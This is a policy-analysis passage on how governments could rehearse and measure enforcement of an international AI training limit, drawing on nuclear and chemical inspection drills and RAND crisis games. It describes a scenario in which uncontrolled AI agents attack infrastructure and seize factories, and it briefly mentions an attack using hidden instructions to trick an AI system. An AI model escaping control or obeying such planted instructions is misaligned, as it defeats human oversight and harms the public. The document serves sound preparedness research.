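No country is known to have requested a real challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, even though members have accused each other of serious violations. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain blamed Russia but did not request a challenge inspection. It instead invited the OPCW to Britain to identify the poison.

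A government has several reasons not to request an inspection. It may have to reveal secret intelligence to direct inspectors to the right place. If they find nothing, the accused country can claim that it has been cleared. The accused country can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser. Each year without a request probably makes the next request seem more hostile. Even if the OPCW passed every exercise, its members might never ask it to carry out an inspection.

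### What carries over to AI

The NRC's force-on-force inspections offer the most useful definition of failure. A plant fails if the attackers destroy the equipment, even if it followed its plan. Organisers of an AI exercise could likewise count it as a failure if the chips did not stop before the imaginary run passed a set number of FLOP, even if the orders were well drafted and everyone cooperated.

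Test-ban inspections fit AI less well because they begin after the violation. An underground explosion leaves radioactive gases and a damaged landscape that inspectors can study for weeks or months. An AI training run may also leave traces in computer logs, but inspectors need to arrive during the run because a finished model is easy to copy. A team that took six days to arrive would use up about a fifth of the 29 days it can take 100,000 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP.

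AI also changes faster than the threats these exercises were designed for. The test-ban organisation waited six years between its first two large exercises and twelve before the third. Even the NRC's three-year interval would be long for AI. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a training run could match one 27 times its size from three years earlier, so a response that passed the last exercise might let a much more capable system through. Repeating an exercise when the threat changes, as the IAEA text advises, would be safer than using fixed dates. A new generation of chips or a better training method would count as such a change.

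Secrecy would be harder to manage between rivals. The NRC publishes the number of failures but keeps the details from possible attackers. The United States and China would have the same reason to hide their weaknesses, yet each would want proof that the other's enforcement worked. They might exchange observers or let a small joint team see the full results, but each would have to trust the other not to exploit what it learned.

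Ministers' willingness to act is the hardest thing to rehearse. Guards in a mock attack do much the same work as they would in a real one, but without live ammunition. Ministers, however, can sign a mock sanctions order without losing an export market, or approve a mock cyberattack without risking a war. An exercise can show whether they answer the phone at night, understand the evidence and have a lawful order ready to sign. It gives only weak evidence that they would sign it if China or the United States threatened to retaliate.

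## What have AI crisis exercises tested so far?

Researchers, officials and company executives have rehearsed AI crises many times, but the main published exercises were all discussions. Participants debated whether to shut AI systems down and often found that they did not know how. No participant had to carry out an order to stop a training run, and no exercise began with a state or company breaking an agreed halt.

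### Early games about an AI race

Researchers including Shahar Avin of Cambridge University have run a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising since 2020. Players act for governments and technology companies and decide over several turns which AI to develop and which policies to adopt. After 43 games in four years, the organisers reported that races between players made the game world less stable. Players often made international agreements, but doubts about whether they would hold came up repeatedly.

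This is probably the closest a well-documented game has come to simulating a violation of a halt. But a game that covers years of AI development in a few hours is much more useful for understanding why players might cheat than for estimating how long it would take to stop them.

RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the US government, has also written a scenario about a halt. In "The Corked Bottle", summarised by geopolitic.ro (2025), the world stops several actors' development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) after a large-scale AI malfunction. AGI usually means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers disagree about the definition. The scenario is a written description, so no players had to enforce the halt.

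### Stopping an AI that nobody controls

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, players decide what the government should do next in the middle of an AI crisis. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of play. That works out to about 13 players in each two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

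Most of the published American runs simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on the crisis, they discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared, and they recommend a course to the president. In a second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they decide again.

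*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise that began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on robots, vehicles, water systems and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, investigators blame AI agents that no one controls. These programs, which act on their own, have spread around the world and started taking over factories.

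In the first turn, the players' response depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, but if it was rogue AI agents, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. They could not easily do both, so they asked for a much faster way to trace an attack.

A government that detected a forbidden training run would face a similar choice. It might want a rival government's help if a company had broken the rules on its own, but would treat the run as a hostile act if the rival had ordered it.

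The players also looked for measures that would make sense no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. In all four runs, they doubted that the United States could carry out a large shutdown. The table lists what they wanted to do and the obstacles they raised.

| What players wanted to do | What stood in the way |
|---|---|
| Switch off the most dangerous robots, drones and other connected machines | They did not know which machines were most at risk, and would need help from manufacturers, some of them abroad |
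| Take vulnerable infrastructure offline | They had no list of what to unplug first, only the government's broad categories of critical infrastructure |
| Attack the rogue AI, with options from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic-pulse weapons | They did not know which method would work |
| Work with China against the rogue AI | They wanted a private channel set up before the crisis |
| Coordinate with companies and allies | The AI might already have compromised the communications network |

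The United States and China have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which may help with the fourth problem. The first two problems are more basic. Players wanted a plan to find, track and shut down compromised systems, and thought the government had not done the work needed to write one.

A forbidden training run would be easier to stop than the rogue agents in one respect, because its chips would be in a building that officials could locate. The agents were already running on other people's machines across the world. Officials would still need to know who could switch the chips off and what else would stop working as a result. Players in the RAND exercises were also unsure about the wider effects of their emergency measures.

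Players asked for seven capabilities and five plans, but not for a legal power to order a shutdown. They did want rules of engagement for fighting an AI, and in two runs they discussed how built-in shutdown switches might affect civil rights. Players advising an imaginary president can easily leave legal questions to someone else, but in a real response a company's lawyers would raise them on the first day.

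### Stopping a rival's programme

Another RAND scenario comes closer to the problem of enforcing a halt against a powerful state. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), American intelligence reports that China has launched a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

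RAND ran this scenario six times. The players had the same facts, but their recommendations depended heavily on what they feared most. Those who worried most about falling behind China recommended countering its progress or speeding up American development, while those who worried more about the danger of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

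The scenario included no halt, and China was not breaking any agreement. A treaty would give ministers a rule to cite and might bring them closer to agreement. But some could still demand that the United States resume its own training if they learned of a secret Chinese run. In Gan's economic model, the leader responds to cheating by resuming training. An exercise that counted any firm response as a success would count this one too, even though it adds a second violation instead of stopping the first.

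Players also had trouble judging whether the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim were technically credible. A training limit would make such judgments easier, because inspectors can count operations without deciding whether a model is AGI. But ministers would still want to know how dangerous the model might be before they risked a confrontation.

Those who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted faster and more aggressive action. Predd and colleagues note that the US government would have to bypass its usual procedures to act that way. If those procedures were too slow for China's programme, which was supposed to take a year, they would be far too slow for a training run that ends in 29 days.

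### Restricting models that already exist

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger set of ten exercises with 119 participants. Players face a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI helped design, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them. They most wanted better biological surveillance, so that health officials would notice an outbreak sooner. They also wanted better monitoring of how the weapons were spreading, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence.

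ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a short summary of the RAND report, adds that containing advanced AI capabilities appeared infeasible and that players preferred to build resilience, for example with more vaccines and treatments. This counts against government plans to control a dangerous model after its release, but it is less relevant to a training halt, which is meant to take effect before the model exists.

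Girven named another scenario, Cyber Surprise, as the subject of a future report in the series.

### A developer that the state had backed

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises held in 2026, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers facing a difficult political choice. RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, developed the exercise programme.

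In the scenario, criminals are using an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer. If ministers act against the company, they would have to admit they failed to govern it properly, and they would damage a business they regard as a national asset. They also depend on the company for information because the state has no reliable way to assess the model's risks itself.

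The government still has some influence over the company at this point. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and contracts to demand more information from developers. Ministers could presumably also press the company to restrict access to the model.

The second turn removes most of that influence. A competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and makes it open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own computers. Criminals can now switch to it, so restricting FlowGPT would hurt the company ministers paid for without stopping the attacks. Pressure on the competitor would come too late to recall the copies people had already downloaded.

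Enforcing a training halt would involve a similar conflict of interest. Under the MIRI draft, each government would be expected to stop forbidden runs on its own territory, including runs by companies that it has funded or relies on for defence. Ministers who had publicly praised such a company would have a reason to accept its explanation or ask for more evidence before acting. If they also believed that a foreign competitor was about to finish a similar model, they could argue that stopping the run would only hurt their own country.

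The officials in the three exercises spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis, because they had not agreed on a threshold beforehand. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that there was no clear threshold for an emergency response when people lose control of an AI. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would settle part of that debate in advance. The officials also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis, and disagreed about whether to share intelligence widely or only with trusted allies.

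### What governments and companies have rehearsed

American officials began running such exercises before the RAND reports appeared. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry for a four-hour tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary and urges governments to assess the most challenging scenarios immediately.

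*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of the US House of Representatives discussed how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Defense One (2026) reports that one attack included an AI misinformation campaign and another used hidden instructions to trick an AI system. The lawmakers practised defending against attacks that used AI, but were not asked to stop AI development.

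Britain is still building the organisation that such an exercise would test. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents. A month later, the Cabinet Office warned in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident of this kind could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments normally prepare for.

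Governments keep many exercises secret, so officials in Washington, Brussels or Beijing may have rehearsed more than they have published. Secret practice could make a response faster, but it would do little to deter violators or reassure treaty partners, who would not know about it.

AI companies hold exercises too. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson confirms that the company's teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". Curi reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are planning for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe, and that much of this work is educating members of Congress. Anthropic declined to comment.

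American agencies have recommended practices that are more useful for enforcement. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to run drills, build ways to terminate AI agents quickly, and check that containment works before letting the agents resume. The last step resembles a small readiness test for resumption, although the guidance is voluntary.

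The guidance also covers a different kind of emergency, a control incident, which it defines as AI agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. If a company's managers deliberately ordered a training run above the legal limit, the AI would be doing what they wanted. The same shutdown equipment might work, but the people trained to use it would be working for the violator.

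### How far the exercises went

Players in the RAND and European exercises mainly practised judging the evidence and deciding what to do, which are the second and third of the six steps between an alarm and a confirmed stop. They did not have to issue a legal order, get an operator to obey it, or check that the chips had stopped.

The format also didn't show how long a response would take. In Robot Insurgency, a week passes in the story between the two turns, but players go straight from one to the next. A week is long enough for most of the MIRI draft's procedure for a suspected violation, and also for two training runs of 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 chips.

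RAND designed the sessions to be short and easy to repeat, with no preparation required. That let busy people take part, but it limited how much detail players could examine. RAND invited people partly for their interest in AI, so these players may have taken the danger more seriously than an ordinary cabinet would. Across the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts.

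The prepared options probably also influenced the answers. Smith and colleagues slightly changed the scenario and the options between runs, and they say their list of needed capabilities is not exhaustive. RAND's analysts used notes from the sessions to decide which issues were most important. They report how many runs raised a concern, but usually not how many players shared it. Girven says the series is meant for preparedness rather than prediction.

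These limits cast more doubt on the decisions players made than on the gaps they found. If experienced officials do not know whom to call to shut down a data centre, a two-hour exercise is long enough to reveal it. Their recommendation to shut it down is much weaker evidence of what they would do in office. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was a better test of how officials act in practice.

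RAND plans to give players better tools in future runs of Robot Insurgency, such as a quick way to trace the attack, and may ask them to criticise prepared response plans. These runs could show whether officials would choose to use a shutdown plan, but testing whether the plan works would require trying to switch off the machines.

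## How could an exercise test the enforcement of a training limit?

A full test of enforcement would continue until inspectors confirmed that the chips had stopped. No published plan describes such a test for AI, so the programme below combines methods from nuclear, chemical and emergency exercises. Its costs and details are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

The programme starts with a tabletop exercise for ministers, followed by an unannounced functional exercise for agencies, a practice challenge inspection, and then a brief shutdown of a real data centre. The IAEA's exercise guide supports this order because starting small gives organisers the experience to run complex exercises later.

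### A tabletop for ministers

The tabletop exercise would show whether ministers agree on who decides, what evidence they need and which response comes first. The people who hold the real powers would take part, along with the deputies who would replace them at night or during an election. They would receive complete draft orders from the legal walk-through and would have to sign one or say what was missing. Other teams would play the company and the government protecting it.

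This tabletop exercise would take a few weeks to plan and a day of about 20 people's time. Like other tabletops, it would not test the speed of the response, because a minister can announce that inspectors will fly tonight without anyone checking whether they have visas.

### An unannounced exercise for agencies

The functional exercise would measure how quickly officials can issue a valid order after an alarm. At a time known only to a few organisers, a duty officer would receive an invented report that a data centre's power use does not match its declared work. Analysts, diplomats, lawyers and an on-call judge would then do their normal jobs from their normal desks. The banks and customs services from the sanctions dry run could also take part.

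The exercise should also cover travel arrangements, which can fail even in a well-established system. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) found that 51 countries had not named a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Another 20 had provided no usable visa information, although the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges them to issue visas in advance.

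A shortage of flights may delay inspectors even if they have visas. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop whose fictional case required 30 inspectors. Two airlines flew to the country each day with ten free seats each, and no charter aircraft were available, so a third of the team would have arrived a day late. A one-day delay would take up about a third of a 2.9-day training run.

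If 150 officials each gave two days, the exercise would take 300 working days, plus several months of planning. It would end with a valid order on paper, so it could not show whether a host would admit inspectors or an operator would obey.

### A practice challenge inspection

At a volunteer data centre, inspectors could practise gaining access, counting chips and judging whether the work was lawful. Ansari rates physical inspections of data centres as feasible today, though labour-intensive. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes trial inspections of only the largest clusters. To help protect trade secrets, inspectors could check only a random sample of chips or racks for tampering.

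Britain held six practice chemical weapons inspections in two years, according to Hansard (1990), the record of its Parliament. By 2002, at least seven other countries, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and the United States, had held trials. Tucker notes that these trials used teams of about ten, whereas a large site could need many more people. An AI exercise should therefore use a full-sized team, or it won't reveal the problems of moving and coordinating one.

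A Foreign Office official told Tucker's workshop that the British trials had also shown that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, provided the host prepared carefully. When hosts in the trials seemed eager to guide the inspectors, the inspectors suspected they were being led away from something.

The 2014 nuclear test-ban exercise in Jordan gives a rough upper limit for the cost. Kimball, in *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, puts the cost of that exercise at $10.3 million, including equipment and services that governments donated. It took four years to prepare, according to CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise begins in Jordan* (2014). An exercise for a training limit, with 30 inspectors in one building for a few days, should cost far less, perhaps several hundred thousand dollars, and take up to a year to plan.

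An AI inspection would also be short enough to practise at full length. The organisers in Jordan had to fit a nuclear inspection that could last 130 days into 30, so the teams worked 12 to 14 hours a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*.

A practice inspection cannot test how inspectors would deal with a host that really wants to keep them out. People playing the host could argue at the gate and cover up equipment, but they would open the door when the organisers told them to.

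### A brief shutdown of a real facility

The last exercise would test whether an order stops the chips. A data centre operator that had agreed to take part would first move its customers' work elsewhere and start a small, lawful training run. Officials would then deliver the order. The operator would switch off the chips, and inspectors would check the power meters and racks and secure the saved copies of the model. After an hour or two, the operator would restart the site. Because a sudden stop could damage equipment, organisers could begin with one rack before trying a whole hall.

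In a second round, outside technicians would have to shut the site down without help from its staff, because a violator's employees might refuse to cooperate. This would show whether the government has people who understand the building.

The price of the chips gives a rough estimate of what a shutdown would cost. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 20,000 H100s would cost about $625 million. Spread over four years, that is about $430,000 for each idle day, not counting lost sales. A shutdown that took one day, including preparation and restart, would therefore cost much less than the Jordan exercise.

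The participants would be the operator's engineers, inspectors, outside technicians and the officials who issue stop orders. The exercise would not test whether a stop order would hold up in court, because the operator's consent would make the shutdown lawful. Nor could it show what would happen if a government sent soldiers to guard the building.

### Five scenarios

The organisers could use the same five scenarios at every level, changing the details each time so that players could not recognise them.

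- **A declared facility exceeds the limit.** Inspectors know the building and the company, and a registered training run continues past its approved size. The facts are fairly clear, so this mainly tests the speed of the legal order and the shutdown. The players must also find out whether the company made an honest mistake.
- **An undeclared facility appears.** A whistleblower describes a hidden data centre, and satellite images partly support the story. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining such images with suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious sites. The exercise would test whether these clues reach the same analyst in time.
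- **An ally's favoured company breaks the limit.** The company supplies the ally's armed forces, and the ally's leader telephones to ask for another week. Organisers can compare the response with how the same officials treated an unpopular company.
- **A state outside the agreement starts a large run.** It has not promised to admit inspectors or obey the council. The players must choose between diplomacy, sanctions, disrupting supplies and more forceful action, and may find that none of them would work in time.
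- **The alarm is false.** The suspicious data centre is doing lawful work, but its owner has good reasons not to explain everything.

These cover two of the three types of violator described in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026): secret state projects and established AI companies. The third is small groups of rogue researchers. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s, which is large enough for many research experiments. An enforcement exercise would be less useful for these groups because the hard part is finding them.

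#### Why include a false alarm?

If every alarm in the exercise programme were real, officials could get a perfect score by shutting down every suspected site. They would learn to act fast and pay less attention to the evidence. In real enforcement, most alarms might be false. If monitoring software wrongly flagged 5% of lawful computing jobs, 1,000 lawful jobs would produce 50 false alarms, and there might be no real violations to find.

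A wrongful shutdown could disrupt hospitals and businesses, and a wrongful accusation could give a government an excuse to leave the agreement. Officials who had made either mistake might also hesitate to act on a later alarm that was real.

The innocent host's innocence should be hard to judge. The host might be a military data centre that refuses to discuss its weapons simulations, or a nervous company that answers too eagerly. Officials would fail if they ordered a shutdown or imposed sanctions without enough evidence. They could ask for an inspection without failing, since that may be the best way to clear the host. Once they learn that the host is innocent, they should also practise withdrawing the accusation and getting the site back to work.

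### What should evaluators measure?

The time to a valid order runs from when the alarm reaches the duty officer until independent lawyers agree that the order names the right law, operator and chips. If officials send a defective order after three hours and correct it after 20, evaluators should record 20 hours.

The time to a confirmed stop runs from the same alarm until inspectors have checked that the chips are off and secured the saved copies of the model. An email from the operator claiming compliance is not enough. For scenarios with a training run, evaluators should also record how many FLOP the run has completed, since the same delay allows more training on a larger cluster.

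Attribution errors should be counted by type, because a single accuracy score would hide the differences between them. Officials may accuse an innocent host or clear a guilty one. They may also identify the right building but blame its government for a training run that a company started alone, which could turn a police matter into an international crisis.

The last measure is the share of corrections that agencies complete before the next test. Evaluators should list the unfinished ones by name, because fixing nine small problems out of ten does not help much if the tenth is that nobody can sign an order at weekends. The OPCW's 2025 update shows why this needs tracking, as it lists the missing visas, entry points and radio frequencies as problems that the organisation had raised in previous reports. Training inspectors cannot solve these problems because only the member governments can supply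 what is missing.

If governments measured their performance the same way in every exercise, they could see whether they were improving, as the test-ban organisation could when it compared its Jordan exercise with earlier ones.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical functional exercise, a company secretly trains a model with 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 H100 chips. At 40% use, the chips perform about 7.9 × 10^18 operations a second, so the run lasts about 14.6 days by the run-time formula. The run passes the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP after a day and a half, before anyone notices. The organisers therefore set the goal of stopping the run before it finishes, rather than before it passes the limit.

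Intelligence analysts detect the run on day 4. The five days for clarification and one day for access come from the draft agreement, and the other times are invented. The chips keep running until the last step.

| Step | Days taken | Finished on day | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the run | 4 | 4 | 27% |
| Assemble the evidence | 2 | 6 | 41% |
| Wait for clarification | 5 | 11 | 75% |
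| Get into the site | 1 | 12 | 82% |
| Issue the order | 1 | 13 | 89% |
| Confirm the stop | 1 | 14 | 96% |

The officials pass with about 15 hours to spare, but the timetable includes no time for the Executive Council to discuss the inspection. If the council took a day, the officials would fail.

The organisers then replay the exercise with one change. The company persuades a judge to suspend the order for two days while the court considers it. The officials work just as fast as before, but the confirmed stop moves to day 16, 1.4 days after the training finishes.

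The replay also shows which changes would help. If the lawyers prepared the order while waiting for the company's answer, they would save a day, but the run would still stop too late, on day 15. If the accusing government requested an inspection without waiting for clarification, it would save five days, and the officials could stop the run on day 11 even with the court's delay.

The original pass offers limited reassurance because the model was already 96% trained when officials stopped the run. Someone who kept a saved copy could finish training it on 1,000 other chips in about 12 days. A stricter test would require officials to stop the run before the halfway point, which it would reach on day 7.3. That would leave them 3.3 days after detection, too little time for even the direct route to an inspection.

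### Joint exercises between rivals

The United States and China would learn more about each other's enforcement if they held some exercises together, but each would also reveal sensitive information. In the worked example, an observer would learn that analysts needed four days to detect the run and that officials needed another ten to stop it. A government planning to cheat could use both numbers. The host of a practice inspection might reveal how it connects its chips or trains its models. The accusing side might expose an informant or the quality of its satellites.

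Organisers could invent the evidence so that neither intelligence service would have to show what it can really detect. A joint team would write a file of fictional power readings, images and witness statements. The exercise would then test how officials use evidence, but not how well they find it.

At a real site, inspectors could watch the chips without seeing much else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that the parties jointly monitor the entrances and point their cameras at the chips. It estimates that joint monitoring of entrances would take less than two years to set up. The parties could also use a data centre in a third country, with ordinary hardware and no secret work.

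After the exercise, the two governments could exchange the main times and errors while keeping the causes of their own failures private. That would protect their weak points, but each would have to trust the other to fix problems it could not see. Britain was more open about its chemical-weapons trials. In July 1990 it gave negotiators in Geneva a 25-page analysis, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990). However, Britain was sharing lessons about its own sites and did not need to reveal how it would catch a rival.

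Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. An AI agreement should say that practice inspections do not count toward this limit. Otherwise a government could volunteer for many exercises and leave fewer real inspections available.

China may not want to take part, and the United States may not want it to. Belfield, writing in 2024, thought an international AI agency made up of American allies was more likely than one that included China. He cited hostility between the two countries, China's objections to American chip controls and Western fears of Chinese espionage. The test-ban organisation has had more success with China on technical cooperation. Although China had not ratified the treaty, the organisation held a workshop there in 2013 to prepare for the Jordan exercise, according to CTBTO's *High level group observes IFE14's field activities*.

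A sensible first step would be to test the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed in 2026. Each could send the other a clearly marked practice message at an unexpected hour and record how long a qualified official took to reply. The MIRI draft allows 36 hours to acknowledge a concern, so the result would show whether that deadline is realistic. Neither side would have to open a data centre or share intelligence.

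### When a drill looks like a real move

Even people who work with drills can mistake one for a real emergency. In January 2018, the recorded message for a missile drill in Hawaii included the word "exercise" but also the phrase "this is not a drill". An emergency worker thought the attack was real and sent a warning to phones across the state. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction.

An official in an AI exercise could similarly send a practice shutdown order to a real operator. Organisers should put the same exercise label on every message, keep mock orders out of the live system and prepare a cancellation notice. They also need a code word for a real emergency that begins during the exercise. The IAEA also recommends a media spokesperson, partly to keep the public from mistaking an exercise for a real event.

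Rival governments are harder to reassure that an exercise is only an exercise. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in its Able Archer exercise, and the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack. If American cyber teams practised disabling a data centre during a dispute with China, Chinese officials might wonder whether the teams were preparing to attack a real one. The teams should use an isolated test network and stay out of the other country's systems.

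A government can also use a drill to hide a real move. In early 2022 Russia said its troops in Belarus were there for an exercise, and some then invaded Ukraine. Announcing that an activity is a drill may therefore not be enough to convince a rival.

Surprise exercises make this problem worse, but governments have found a partial solution. Under the Vienna Document of 2011, the United States, Russia and most European countries agreed to announce large military exercises at least 42 days ahead. If commanders wanted to surprise their own troops, their government could wait until the exercise began to announce it. Organisers of an AI exercise could similarly notify rival governments when the first invented alarm reached the duty officer.

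The real shutdown would need observers as well as a notice, because a rival might suspect the operator of using the shutdown to move chips to a secret site. The rival's observers could watch the exits during the shutdown and check a random sample of the chips' serial numbers before and after.

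## What does passing an exercise prove?

Officials who stop an imaginary training run in time show that their response can work. That success is much weaker evidence of how often it would work, because a response that fails one time in four will still pass most exercises.

### How many passes are enough?

Suppose that exercises are independent of each other and closely resemble a real violation. If the response fails with probability p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before such a run of passes became less than 5% likely. That gives an upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence:

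p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Passes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

Governments that held one full exercise a year would need 59 years to bring the limit below 5%, or 93 years if they failed one exercise.

They could test single steps much more often, for example by calling the duty officer every week. But a response succeeds only if every step works. If each of the five steps after the alarm works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five work only 77% of the time. To reach 95% overall, each step would have to work about 99% of the time, and demonstrating that for one step would take 299 straight passes.

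Real exercises are not independent. The same officials use the same plan, often in scenarios written by the same people, so a flaw can go unnoticed through ten exercises and then cause a failure in a real crisis. Agencies also correct mistakes between exercises, so older results describe an earlier version of the response.

Exercises also don't closely resemble real violations. A violator chooses when and how to break the rules, and may have studied the exercises for weaknesses. Organisers can partly compensate by making the exercise harder, which may matter more than repeating it.

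In an illustrative case, observers think a country's response is equally likely to be sound or broken, and a sound response would pass 95% of the time. If the exercise is so easy that a broken response would pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the observers' confidence that the response is sound from 50% to only 61%. If the exercise is hard enough that a broken response would pass just 10% of the time, a pass raises their confidence to 90%. A failure is informative either way, lowering their confidence to 11% after the easy exercise and 5% after the hard one.

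### Failures that nobody corrected

In August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed a flu pandemic with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the department was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It would also need more than $10 billion immediately, which it did not have. Officials were unsure how to use the Defense Production Act, one of the laws that might help to stop a training run.

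HHS finished the report in January 2020, so it had almost no time to correct anything before COVID-19 arrived. But many of the problems were old. The Democratic majority of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) counted more than ten preparedness recommendations made since 2007 that agencies had still not carried out. In January 2020 the department's two emergency funds were nearly empty, and the White House did not ask Congress for more money until late February. In March President Trump put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge instead of HHS. No earlier pandemic plan had considered that arrangement, so officials had rehearsed with a different agency in charge.

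Britain had more time to fix the problems its exercise found. More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day flu exercise in October 2016, and its organisers concluded that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020. Ministers had set up a board to act on them, but it did not meet for a year from November 2018, as officials moved to planning for a no-deal Brexit. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's work had reassured him. The follow-up may therefore have done some harm by making a minister think that officials were dealing with the problem.

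Cygnus also began in the seventh week of the imaginary pandemic, so nobody practised stopping the virus early. An AI exercise that began with the evidence already agreed would similarly skip one of the slowest steps.

The National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) reports that a government review in February and March 2020 judged 82% of pandemic plans unable to meet the demands of a real incident. Only 9 of 76 plans dealt properly with the loss of suppliers or partner organisations, although a 2007 exercise had already shown that organisations needed to coordinate plans with their partners.

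In July 2004, more than 300 officials and experts worked through an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans and killed 67,000 people. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's inquiry into Hurricane Katrina, explains that the organisers had dropped pre-storm evacuation from the exercise, partly to save money and partly because other plans covered it. They postponed a follow-up session because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. When participants discussed transport in July 2005, they estimated that this part of the plan was less than 10% done. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall, but no level of government had arranged them when Katrina struck a month later. Rescuers took people to dry ground, where some waited for days without food or water because no transport came.

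Money was probably not the only obstacle. PBS (2006) reports that only two of more than 200 homeland security exercises listed for 2004 dealt with hurricanes, because the government was concentrating on terrorism.

None of these exercises ended in a false pass. Participants found serious weaknesses, and the agencies responsible then ran out of time, money or interest. If a halt on AI training depended on an enforcement exercise, governments would have to retest the corrected response before counting it as ready.

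### Passes that meant little

The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, an American war game, changed the result while the exercise was running. The exercise cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces of an unnamed enemy in the Gulf. Zenko (2015) recounts in *Millennium Challenge* that Van Riper attacked first, with missiles and speedboats full of explosives, and sank 19 American ships in about ten minutes.

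The controllers refloated the ships. Real troops were waiting to practise a landing and were available for only 36 hours. In his report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper wrote that the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed because they based their figures on the minimum the American side needed to continue. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The controllers also forbade Van Riper's forces to fire on American transport aircraft.

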